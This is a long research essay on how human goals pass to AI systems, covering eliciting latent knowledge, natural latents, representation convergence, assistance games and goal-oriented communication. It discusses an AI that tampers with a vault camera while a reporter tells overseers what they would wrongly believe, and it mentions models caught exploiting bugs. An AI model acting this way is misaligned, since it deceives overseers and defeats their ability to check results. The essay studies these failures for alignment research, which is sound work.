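Nixon applies the theory to training AI on human feedback and describes this application as qualitative. Nobody knows how many classes a person or a language model has, so nobody can calculate the critical rate for such a pair. Another difficulty is that Nixon makes the AI the sender, because it has more memory, and the human the receiver, but feedback about what people want travels from the human to the AI. When the receiver has more memory, it can draw every distinction the sender draws, and the critical rate is zero.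 The receiver then faces the problem de Blanc described.

### What people can't judge for themselves

A principal often relies on an AI's reports to judge whether she has got what she wanted, so it matters if her categories are coarser than the AI's. *The Pointers Problem* describes an imaginary AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country but doesn't appear in the pictures. She can judge only by what she sees, so she ranks that world equal to another with no genocide, even though her goal is about the worlds themselves and she would much prefer the second.

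*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) frames this as a training problem. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted videos look good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might lose the diamond and tamper with the camera. To predict the video, the AI must have represented the tampering somehow. So the designers add a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions using the AI's internal model, and train it on cases simple enough for people to label correctly.

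They hope to get a direct translator. The AI's model might record what is at every point in space, while the person thinks only of places such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A direct translator uses the AI's detailed record to work out which of the person's categories applies, much as φ does, and reports what she should believe. They may instead get a human simulator, which works out what she would believe if she watched the video.

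| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief took it and tampered with the camera undetectably | A diamond | No | Yes |

People can label only the first two rows reliably, and on those rows the two reporters give the same answers. Training therefore does not favour the translator, and if people mislabel some examples, it favours the simulator, which reproduces their mistakes.

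A preference for simplicity may not help either. The size of a human simulator depends on how complicated a person's model of the world is, while a direct translator may grow with the AI's model. Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising reporters that do a lot of computation. This looks more promising, because a translator can reuse the AI's own reasoning, while a simulator has to reason as a person would from the video. But if the training cases are easy for a person to work out, the simulator may still need less computation. They couldn't rule out that a cleverly chosen set of cases would solve this, and left the question for further research.

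Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) look for methods that work in the worst case, so their examples show how training could go wrong, not how often it does. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions, assumes that the AI's model and the person's reflect the same reality and that a correct translation between them exists. According to the call, finding that translation is likely to be especially hard when their categories differ severely. Researchers studying natural latents look for conditions that would guarantee a translation.

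Christiano and colleagues need translations only for mundane questions, such as whether the diamond is on its pedestal, because they think a person could judge an AI's plans well enough from the answers. This avoids cases like carbon-14 and chimpanzees, where even a perfect translator would have nothing definite to translate into.

### How much of the loss is the receiver's

Changing a coarse receiver shows how much of the loss is due to it. When Nixon gave the receiver in the five-state world a second memory state, its classes rose from 289 to 774, and the critical rate fell from 1.43 bits per step to 0.01. Above the critical rate, a receiver with one memory state still had a gap in intention of 0.52 in RockSample, a standard test problem. With two states the gap could fall to 0.17, and with three to 0.11. The sender was the same each time, so most of the loss depended on the receiver. A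 principal who can't replace the receiver can sometimes say more instead. The agent that knows only "music: yes/no" can't interpret "quiet", but it can book the library if the organiser names it.

A receiver that draws finer distinctions than the principal can get the goal wrong only if the principal has a preference about those distinctions. The principal who wanted to stand near the heater had a definite goal, and a receiver that knew about the heater would have chosen the right cell. Someone who has never heard of isotopes may have no preference, stated or unstated, about carbon-14 diamonds. In that case there is no intended goal to miss, and regret isn't defined until she forms a view. A receiver that goes ahead without asking makes the decision for her, as would a receiver that never noticed the difference, though by accident.

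The two reporters in the vault received the same questions and answers, but only one would report the theft, so the loss is receiver-dependent by definition. The principal can't get the better receiver by sending more examples of the same kind, because she can label only the cases where she can already tell what really happened.

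## The case that shared concepts let goals pass between different minds

Children face the receiver's problem whenever they hear a new word, and they usually solve it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn words from only a handful of examples. If a child began with a billion possible meanings and each example ruled out half, three examples would leave 125 million. Real examples may rule out more than half, but she must still have dismissed nearly all the possible meanings before she heard the word. Quine's rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life, fit the examples as well as rabbits do, yet children don't seem to consider them.

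Wentworth expects something similar of machines. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts summarise whatever information about a part of the world is relevant far away from it, and that many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same concepts. If he is right, a principal only has to point to a concept the receiver already has.

### When one mind's concept must exist in another's

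Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions that would guarantee this. Suppose Alice and Bob have each learned a model of the same surroundings. Each model contains latent variables, which are hidden quantities that explain the observations. Both have recordings of a room from two evenings, and they agree on how probable every possible pair of recordings is. But Alice explains the recordings by whether the room has a hum, while Bob explains them by the movement of the air. Alice wants to be sure that her concept is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

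Suppose a recording reveals only whether the room has a hum, which never changes, and whether a dog barked. The dog's barking on one evening is unrelated to its barking on the other.

A concept mediates between the recordings if it accounts for all the dependence between them. Once someone knows its value, hearing one recording is no further help in predicting the other. In symbols, a concept Λ mediates between observations X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> if

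$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

A concept is redundant if either recording alone is enough to recover it, so that Λ = f<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>) = f<sub>2</sub>(X<sub>2</sub>) for some functions f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub>. "Hum" meets both conditions. "The dog barked on the first evening" is not redundant, because the second recording contains no evidence of it. Wentworth and Lorell call a concept that meets both conditions a natural latent.

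They prove that if Bob's concept mediates and Alice's is redundant, Bob's determines Alice's. Suppose it didn't, and some value of Bob's concept left an even chance of a hum. Because his concept mediates, the two recordings would then be independent, like two coin tosses, and half the time only one would contain a hum. But the hum never changes, so the recordings always match. Independent results can always match only if just one result is possible, so Bob's concept must determine whether the room has a hum, even if he has no word for it.

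Alice can't choose which concept Bob uses. The table shows some that he might use, and whether each would determine two of her concepts.

| Bob's concept | Does it mediate? | Does it determine "hum"? | Does it determine "hum, plus whether the dog barked on the first evening"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everything in the first recording | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everything in the second recording | Yes | Yes | No |
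| Whether the dog barked on the first evening | No | No | No |

A whole recording counts as a mediating concept, because someone who knows everything in the first recording can't learn any more about it from the second. So if Alice wants a guarantee for every mediating concept Bob might use, hers must be computable from each recording alone, which is the redundancy condition. Her longer concept mediates but is not redundant, and two of Bob's three mediating concepts fail to determine it. The bottom row shows why Bob's concept has to mediate, since one that leaves some of the dependence between the recordings unexplained may leave out the hum.

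Alice's concept only has to be redundant for Bob's to be translated into it. If her concept also mediates, she can use it to work out any redundant concept of Bob's. When both use natural latents, their concepts carry the same information under different labels.

So if Alice values rooms only by whether they hum, Bob's model must contain the information he needs to compute her utility. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could apply the same test to their theories. If an old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and a new one explains everything that connects them, any natural latent in the old theory will carry over to the new one. That would let an agent avoid one of de Blanc's ontological crises, at least for goals that depend only on natural latents.

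### Temperature, coins and approximation

Concepts that meet the conditions exactly are rare, but many come close. In a container of gas that has settled to a steady state, any moderately large portion gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. It also approximately mediates between distant portions, because the molecules' chaotic motion leaves those portions with almost nothing else in common. Similarly, if a system keeps one feature over time while everything else about it gets scrambled, that feature is approximately a natural latent between the system's earlier and later states.

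Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits. Suppose Carol has no idea of a coin's bias and flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent once she knows it. The concept to translate is the median of the first batch, which is in effect whichever of heads or tails came up more often. The second batch nearly always has the same median, but it may not if the coin is close to fair. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, compared with 1 bit before any flips.

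In general, the uncertainty about Alice's concept that remains for someone who knows Bob's is at most

$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

where ε<sub>med</sub> measures how far Bob's concept falls short of mediating, and ε<sub>red</sub> is the most uncertainty that either observation leaves about Alice's. For the coin this is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Someone who thinks only in terms of bias can therefore nearly always say what the median was. Small failures of the conditions cause only small failures of translation.

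The limit is looser when there are many observations. For 1,000 rolls of a die, comparing the first 500 with the last 500 is better than treating every roll as a separate observation.

### Whether neural networks arrive at the same concepts

As evidence that concepts converge in practice, Wentworth and Lorell mention that language works at all, that engineers can merge separately trained networks, and that researchers find interpretable structure inside networks. They also cite a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues that introduced the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that as neural networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, whether they learn from text, images or something else.

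A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and two inputs are neighbours if their lists are similar. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision model.

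Later work has weakened this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity inflate the scores of large networks. Networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers can look similar even when unrelated, and networks with more layers give more chances for a pair of layers to match by luck. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that captions no longer matched pictures, repeated the comparison, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffled data usually produced.

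Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One measure compares the overall arrangement of the inputs, and its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For a measure of shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

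*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even this agreement is coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, and some may count as neighbours only because nothing closer is available. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the share of neighbours common to a vision model and a language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Given a picture of a car, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

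*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) offers a partial defence by proving that the fall in agreement is at least partly an effect of scale, because finding the same ten items among 15 million is a much stricter test. But on the same test, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours. When Koepke and colleagues expanded the neighbourhood to 1% of the larger collection, the agreement between vision and language held steady. So the two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

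Better models and longer descriptions may not close the gap between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that on tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models no longer followed the trend Huh and colleagues reported, though it partly continued on simpler language tests. Captions of up to 500 words brought vision and language models closer together, but most of the benefit came within the first 100 to 250 words. Even then, agreement between vision and language models about how similar the pictures were overall was only 51 to 58% of the agreement between two vision models.

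Six language models, by contrast, agreed almost perfectly about the similarity of pictures within a category, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. That is encouraging for passing tasks between language models, but less so when an organiser asks for "somewhere like the library" and is thinking of how the library looks. All these models also learned from overlapping internet data, so their agreement is weak evidence about minds with a different history. Two networks could also share neighbours without either having concepts that mediate or are redundant.

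Research on brains gives similarly mixed results. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) presents a way to recover a space shared by different people's brains directly from brain data, without using a neural network as a guide. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of electrical brain activity from six people watching a television series, and compared how networks represented those recordings with how other networks represented the series' pictures and language. Measures of local and global similarity gave different results. Waehner and colleagues suggest that local similarity may reflect simple sensory features, while global similarity may capture a weaker similarity of meaning. If so, local similarity is not always a sign of shared concepts.

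Averages also hide differences between inputs. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) shows that researchers can raise or lower the agreement between vision and language models by choosing which pictures to use. A principal needs to know whether the receiver shares the particular concept in her goal, and she can't learn that from an average over thousands of pictures.

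### Why language may be necessary

Shared concepts are useful only if the principal can indicate which of them she means. LaCroix (2022) argues in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that the principal needs language to do this for demanding goals.

He treats giving values to an AI system as a case of the economists' principal–agent problem, and argues that the real source of the problem is imperfect information. If the principal and the agent have all the same information, the principal can write a complete contract, and it doesn't matter if their values differ. If information is imperfect, things can go wrong even when their values match. So the solution must involve transferring information, and more complex values require a more powerful way of transferring it.

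According to LaCroix, language is uniquely powerful because it is compositional, which means that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. A limited vocabulary and a finite set of rules can therefore produce an unlimited number of messages. Some combinations are simple, such as "cute dog", which describes something that is both cute and a dog. But language also has words like "unless", which let an organiser ask for a room that is quiet unless her own guests are making the noise. No known animal communication system can combine signals in this way.

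LaCroix doesn't regard the argument as definitive, and its treatment of contracts is open to doubt. Sharing all information would solve the problem only if the principal could also enforce the contract, which might be impossible with a very powerful agent. LaCroix accepts that incentives matter, but replies that an agent must understand a penalty before the penalty can change its objectives. Language may not always be the best means of conveying a goal, either. Koepke and colleagues note that images contain spatial and textural details that text captures only partly, so an organiser might do better to send a photograph.

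Compositionality also doesn't ensure that the parts of a sentence mean the same to both sides. Natural latents could help. Wentworth and Lorell recommend that agents who want to communicate look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words for those. But LaCroix claims only that language is necessary, not that it is sufficient, and the models that METR caught exploiting bugs could already use language well.

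### Concepts that may not carry over

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) says his main disagreement with Yudkowsky is about whether AI will share human concepts. Yudkowsky had written that AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth agrees that the outlook would be terrible if human concepts didn't translate. An AI that couldn't represent what people mean couldn't follow their instructions reliably, and one that wanted to keep humans around might preserve something that people wouldn't recognise as human. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right at about 10 to 20%.

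In a reply to the post, Yudkowsky took a more moderate position. He wouldn't be surprised to find the concept of an electron in an AI, but he expects larger differences in concepts to do with action, and the largest in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, whether something is "easy to understand" depends on who is trying to understand it, and an AI with nothing like effort may have no such concept. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective, because many of them concern people's own feelings or their wish to control their own future.

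Other commenters replied that people's minds are part of the world too, so an AI that has to predict people has good reason to represent what they value. One compared this to predicting students' mistakes in a maths class, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. Similarly, people's clumsy attempts to describe their values would be easier to predict for an AI that knew what they were trying to say. Wentworth thinks an AI might well have the concept "easy for a human to understand" but would use it very differently from a person. He also hopes to use the first powerful systems mainly for science and engineering, where such concepts matter less.

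Some pairs of observations have no natural latent, so the theorem also shows what a failure would look like. Suppose rain falls on half of all evenings, and tomorrow's weather matches tonight's 70% of the time. "Rain tonight" mediates between the two evenings, but it is far from redundant, because knowing tomorrow's weather still leaves 0.88 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about it. The only concept that can be recovered with certainty from each evening alone is a trivial one that never changes.

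A person's tastes may be a better candidate for a natural latent. Her bookings this year and next year both reflect them, just as both batches of flips reflect the bias of Carol's coin. But her bookings in both years will also reflect her stable habits and mistakes. A natural latent in her behaviour would therefore mix her wishes with her errors, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't separate the two would still apply.

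### Whether a better predictor would use human concepts

A sufficiently good predictor might have no use for human concepts. Wentworth, arguing against his own expectations, imagined an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. It would simulate people in complete physical detail but never reason in terms of people or wishes.

A reader objected that such an AI would surely learn human concepts in order to talk to us, just as a physicist can answer a school mechanics question without using relativity. Wentworth questioned whether it would need to, since it could simulate the effects of every sound it could play through its speaker and choose the one with the best result. In an exam, it could predict which answers the grader would mark correct without thinking about what the questions meant.

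The reader then asked why this mattered if the AI performed as well as one that used human concepts. Wentworth answered that it would perform well at the goal as *it* understood it. If someone asked it to improve a company in ways that people would accept, its notions of "company" and "accept" might match ours in familiar cases but differ widely in others. Another commenter added that the danger is greatest when nobody is there to judge the results. While a person is checking them, the AI only has to predict her reaction. Without her, it must rely on whatever represented her approval in its own model, which might be some physical pattern that happened to accompany approval during training.

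The theorem doesn't settle this dispute. The quantum fields in a container of gas determine its temperature, so temperature is a function of the AI's latent variables, as Wentworth and Lorell prove. But the theorem doesn't limit how complicated that function can be, and the AI might never compute it. In that case, a translation of the principal's concept would exist, but the agent wouldn't use it.

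Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect that real systems would use natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information that a mediating concept can have, so it should suit a system that can pass only limited information between its parts. It also contains the most information that a redundant concept can have, so it should suit a system that can't rely on any single input. They offer these reasons as intuitions, not theorems. The imaginary AI has neither limit, but any real machine would, because nobody could build one that simulated the world in that much detail. The example therefore shows that a capable mind could do without human concepts, but it doesn't show that the minds people are likely to build would do so.

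One commenter argued that an AI with completely alien concepts would be much less dangerous than people fear, because it couldn't read human science and would have to rediscover physics through slow experiments. The commenter added that an AI that could understand our science could probably understand our values too. The first claim seems right, but the second assumes that an AI able to understand science would also be able to understand values, and Yudkowsky's distinction between electrons and reflective concepts is a reason to doubt that.

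An AI could also understand human concepts perfectly and find that they fit the world badly. Another commenter compared this to an adult listening to a four-year-old who thinks governments do bad things because they contain Evil people, and who wants to replace those people with Good ones. The adult knows exactly what the child means but can't carry out the plan, because people don't divide neatly into Good and Evil.

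Language models are a more hopeful case because they learn from human writing. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a reader cited work at Anthropic and OpenAI that broke down the internal activity of models into "features", most of which seemed to match familiar concepts. The lead author on OpenAI's study of GPT-4 replied that this was weak evidence, because most features had no simple explanation that predicted exactly when they would be active. The features also missed much of what the model had learned. Using only what they captured, it performed about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power. The exchange concerned models from 2024, and the concepts in today's far more capable models could be closer to human ones or further from them.

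### Finding the translation

Wentworth and Lorell say that even where natural latents exist, the agents must still do the hard work of matching words to latents. Alice and Bob must also agree on the probabilities of the observations and on how to divide the world into parts. A booking agent that knows rooms only through a database doesn't even share the organiser's observations. Children do match words to the right latents, but their brains and surroundings are much like those of the adults who teach them.

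Training won't necessarily find the translation either, as the example of the two reporters in the vault shows. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, an account of their research, Wentworth and Lorell propose to learn more by checking their mathematics against many ordinary physical systems. They expect the main obstacle to remain how well humans understand such foundations, even if AI does some of the work.

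### Understanding a value without adopting it

An AI could share the principal's concepts, find the right translation and still pursue something else. A commenter on Wentworth's post distinguished an AI that can predict how people would rate an outcome from one whose goal is to bring about outcomes that people rate highly. An AI may learn to predict ratings because good predictions are useful, but that wouldn't give it the goal. The commenter knows that his neighbour would be delighted to receive $10,000 from him, but the neighbour can't make him want to pay.

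Having a concept may still be connected to caring about it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* contrasts AI training with evolution. Natural selection could never have made our ancestors care directly about inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes, because they had no such concept. AI systems may understand "helpfulness" and "honesty" early in their development, which makes these concepts more likely to shape what they want. The essay accepts that an AI could understand the concepts without being motivated by them.

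Yudkowsky suspects that the disagreement is more about this than about whether concepts are shared. He doubts that machine learning can reliably point an AI in the direction its builders intend, even if a fairly short translation exists. Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to do that either, but he hopes other methods of giving an AI its goal will.

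## The case that checking results can replace shared understanding

A tourist who doesn't speak the local language can still reach the station by asking the way. He guesses that one word means "left" and another "straight on", follows the directions, and tries a different guess if he ends up at the harbour. Sudan, in *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, uses this sort of example to argue that communication is a means to an end, so it succeeds if the people involved get what they wanted. The tourist doesn't need to learn most of the language, but he must be able to recognise the station, or he can't tell when a guess is wrong. If delegation works the same way, it matters less whether an AI shares human concepts.

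### The user, the server and the referee

Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, expressed this idea mathematically. The user is the party with the goal, and the server is whatever the user needs help from, such as a printer. The user doesn't know which of many possible servers it is dealing with, and they may all use different languages. An imaginary referee decides whether the user has achieved the goal by watching only the state of the world, so the goal stays fixed however the user and server interpret their messages. The user corresponds to the principal and the server to the receiver, although the server never has to acquire the goal.

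Most of the theory concerns tasks that never end, such as printing one document after another. The user succeeds if only a finite number of documents are misprinted. A server is helpful if at least one user strategy would succeed with it from every starting state.

Sensing is a test that the user can run on what it has seen, which returns 1 for progress and 0 for failure. The test is safe if a failing attempt always produces more 0s, however long it lasts. It is viable if, with some suitable server, the 0s eventually stop. Both properties are needed, because a test that always returns 0 is safe and one that always returns 1 is viable, but neither gives the user any information.

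The main result assumes a list of possible user strategies. For every server in the class, some strategy on the list must come with a test that is viable with that server and safe with all the others. Goldreich and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a single universal strategy succeeds with every server in the class. Roughly, if a server could have helped somebody, it can help any user who can sense progress.

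### Trying one interpretation after another

The universal strategy tries the strategies on the list in order. It follows each one for a grace period, so that any earlier confusion can clear up, and then moves to the next one as soon as the test gives 0. Because the test is safe, the user eventually drops any failing strategy, and once it reaches one that suits the server, it keeps it because the test is viable. If the test sometimes gives a false alarm, the user has to go back over the list repeatedly, but it still succeeds.

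In Goldreich and colleagues' simplest example, the user wants to print a series of 0s and 1s. One printer prints whatever it receives, and another prints the opposite. Without feedback, no user can succeed with both, because the same message makes one of them print 0 and the other 1. But if the user can see whether the last page was right, it can start by sending each digit unchanged and switch to sending the opposite after a wrong page. The same method would work for a computer that doesn't know whether a printer expects PostScript or PDF files.

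A user can sometimes check work that it couldn't do itself. Two of the three researchers had earlier studied a weak computer that must get answers to hard problems from a powerful one whose language it doesn't know. They showed that the weak computer can do this for any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, because it can question the powerful one in a way that exposes wrong answers. This strongly supports checking, since people often delegate a task because they can't do it themselves.

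### Tasks that end

When work never ends, the user doesn't always need to sense progress. If the referee only requires the right message to arrive during each session and ignores any wrong ones, the user can try one strategy in the first session, two in the second and so on. From some session onwards, every session will include a strategy that works, even if the user never finds out which one it is. An organiser who sends each month's invitation in 20 languages is using this method, which works because guests ignore invitations they can't read. It would be a poor way to book a venue, because she would have to pay for 20 rooms.

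When a task has to end, the user must decide when to stop. If the user reliably stops only after succeeding, its stopping rule is a test of success. Any strategy that works with the whole class of servers therefore needs sensing, which is a way to test for success. For example, a couple booking a room for their wedding need to know beforehand whether it is right, while someone who holds an event every month can learn from a bad evening.

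### A million tries

If there are 2<sup>20</sup> possible interpretations and nothing to help the user choose between them, finding the right one takes about a million tries in the worst case and half a million on average. With a shared code, the user could specify it in 20 bits.

Goldreich and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid a cost of this kind. They take a helpful server and add a password of ℓ bits, without which it does nothing. It is still helpful, because a user who knows the password loses nothing. But for any user strategy, some password leads to at least

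$$2^{(\ell-3)/2}$$

errors, or about 360 for a 20-bit password. This figure is low because it allows for referees who often withhold their verdict. If the referee gives a verdict at every step, their proof implies at least 2<sup>ℓ−2</sup> errors on average, which is about 262,000. The user can't speed up the search, because a wrong password reveals nothing about the right one.

Most languages, unlike passwords, can be learned piece by piece. A tourist who works out the word for "left" can use it in every later set of directions. Goldreich and colleagues conjecture that for some natural classes of servers, the overhead grows only with the logarithm of the number of interpretations, so for a million interpretations it would be nearer 20 than a million. *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022), a survey, describes research that links this problem to on-line learning, in which an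 algorithm improves its predictions one case at a time. It also notes that the theory has so far covered only simple systems, such as a computer and a printer.

The user can also save time by trying the likeliest interpretations first. An interpretation with probability p will then be reached within 1/p tries. One with a probability of 1/1,024 could take as many as 1,024 tries, although 10 bits would be enough to identify it. So checking can make up for a lack of shared understanding, but the number of tries it may take rises steeply as the right interpretation becomes less likely.

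### A receiver that knows it is uncertain

Goldreich and colleagues leave all the adapting to the user, but in an assistance game the receiver adapts too. The principal and an AI assistant get the same reward, but only the principal knows what that reward depends on. The assistant starts with a prior over her possible goals and treats her actions as evidence about them. Since her reward is also its own, it has a reason to find out what she wants.

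Suppose an organiser asks for a "quiet" room, and the assistant isn't sure whether they want one without noise or one where people can talk privately.

| Room | Her rating if she wants no noise | Her rating if she wants privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 10 | 2 |
| Private dining room | 2 | 10 |

Let p be the probability, in the assistant's view, that she wants no noise, and suppose that answering a question costs her 1 point of time and annoyance. Booking the library without asking is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) on average, while asking first is worth 9. When p is 0.7, booking the library is worth only 7.6, so the assistant should ask. When p is 0.95, it is worth 9.6, so the assistant should just book. More generally, with two goals and a known loss from acting on the wrong one, asking is better if

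$$P(\text{wrong goal}) \times \text{loss} > \text{cost of asking}$$

The loss is 8, so the assistant should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 1 in 8. At p = 0.7, a third room that she would rate 9.5 in either case, like the step-free room that suited both organisers, would be better than asking.

An assistant that infers goals can consider far more of them than one that tries them one at a time, because a single action by the principal can rule out many at once. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier studies of assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer, while its own environment has about 10<sup>400</sup>. Specifying one of those goals would take about 1,330 bits.

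Some agreement beforehand still helps. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents methods for a person and an assistant to learn to work together over T rounds. Their total shortfall, measured against about 63% of the best possible result, grows roughly as T<sup>3/4</sup>. If they first agree on a code that links the person's actions to what the assistant should do, it grows only as the square root of T. Ignoring constants, the shortfall over 10,000 rounds would be 100 with the code and 1,000 without it.

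*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the assistant is uncertain which utility function the person has but assumes that she has one. If some of her values can't be weighed against each other, there may be no such function to find, and her answers to the assistant's questions would only seem to reveal one. The problem doesn't matter much for a choice between two rooms, but it could for an assistant that makes decisions about someone's medical care.

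### Asking why the principal chose those words

A literal receiver considers which goals fit an instruction, while a pragmatic one also considers why the principal gave that instruction and not another. Wentworth has proposed building this into AI as a communication prior, the assumption that people choose their words to be understood.

An organiser can send only one word to identify one of three equally likely venues. The library is quiet, the chapel is quiet and step-free, and the hotel is step-free and has parking. In Wentworth's procedure, the receiver starts with the word's literal meaning. It then keeps only the venues for which that word would have been the organiser's best choice, given how the receiver interpreted words in the previous round.

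| Word | Literal reading | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Quiet" | Library or chapel | Library or chapel | Library |
| "Step-free" | Chapel or hotel | Chapel | Chapel |
| "Parking" | Hotel | Hotel | Hotel |

If she had wanted the hotel, she would have said "parking", so "step-free" must mean the chapel. Since "step-free" means the chapel, "quiet" must mean the library. Each of the three words now identifies exactly one place, without any discussion of what the words mean.

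Wentworth suggests that an AI could treat its own program as evidence of what its programmers meant. It might then correct small mistakes in the program, or in its model of the programmers, as long as both were close enough to start with. He acknowledges that people don't reliably reason through several rounds like this, so the AI would need a realistic model of how they choose their words. It would still need a way to identify human values. If the AI can reinterpret everything, it also has no fixed rule to fall back on when it starts too far from what people meant.

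*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how much a pragmatic reading can gain. A person and a robot are building a shape from blocks. They have a tower of two blocks, and each will add one more, starting with the person. One shape needs both blocks beside the tower, and the other needs one beside it and one on top. The robot gives the first shape probability b, and the person puts her block beside the tower.

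A literal robot assumes that she acts as she would if she were building alone. Someone who wanted both blocks beside the tower would be sure to make this move, and someone who wanted the other shape would make it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first shape rises to

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If b was 0.2, it is now 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top. Whenever b is below 1/3, a person who wants both blocks beside the tower can't get that result, whatever she does.

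A pragmatic robot assumes she is also trying to inform it. If she had wanted the other shape, she would have put her block on top, because then even a literal robot would have been certain of her goal. A block beside the tower must therefore mean she wants both there. If she is perfectly rational, the robot can be certain of this after one move, whatever b was. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the method gives the best possible result whenever this kind of reasoning gives each goal its own signal without any loss to the person.

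Other researchers have objected that a pragmatic robot depends more on having the right model of the person. In the same example, suppose 20% of people want both blocks beside the tower, and nobody is trying to signal. The literal robot always builds the more popular shape, so it satisfies 80% of them. The pragmatic robot misreads everyone who wants the popular shape but happens to start beside the tower, so it satisfies only 60%. It does better than the literal robot only if more than half the people who want the popular shape deliberately signal it.

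Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, even when its model is wrong, and so gives people more control over the result. This helps people who use the robot often enough to learn how it behaves more than it helps first-time users.

### Whether mistakes stay affordable

The universal strategy acts on its current guess and corrects it later. Goldreich and colleagues defend this by arguing that wrong guesses do only a bounded amount of damage, whereas a user who waited for certainty might wait forever. But they measure damage by the number of errors, and a single error can be very serious. Their definition of a helpful server also requires that the user can still succeed from any state, which excludes cases where one mistake makes success impossible. For tasks that end, they call a state "doomed" if the task is about to finish whatever the user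 does, and they guarantee nothing from such a state.

They present their strategies as proofs of what is possible and don't recommend using them as they stand. They also suggest two ways to reduce the damage. If the user can reset the server, earlier confusion doesn't carry over. The user can also try out its current strategy on small, low-stakes practice cases. Similarly, an organiser could ask an agent to make provisional bookings until she trusts it. But practice helps only if it exposes the fault, and Wittgenstein's pupil would have passed every exercise with numbers below 1000.

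### What the principal can see

Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal Semantic Communication II*, distinguish what a user wants, which may include facts it can't observe, from goals it can check using what it observes. They prove that, under some technical conditions, a user can achieve what it wants with every helpful server only if achieving some checkable goal guarantees what it wants. An organiser who wants a quiet room for the evening can check that she has a booking confirmation, but the confirmation doesn't guarantee quiet. She could get better evidence by visiting the room at the same time of day or by asking people who have used it.

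If the principal sees only part of the result, what she sees may depend on the receiver. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked whether an assistant that shares the principal's goal would ever hide information from her. In one of their examples, the assistant installs software, which works half the time, and chooses whether the principal gets a report on the installation. If she then runs an experiment, she gains 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a report, running the experiment has an average value of −0.5, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a report, she runs it only when the software works and gets 0.5 on average, so the assistant turns reporting on.

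In other cases, the best assistant hides information from the user. Suppose she has to choose from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other programs. If it can't tell her, it should remove the incompatible ones from the list. Emmons and colleagues prove that hiding information for this reason is unnecessary if the assistant can freely tell her everything it knows in a form she understands.

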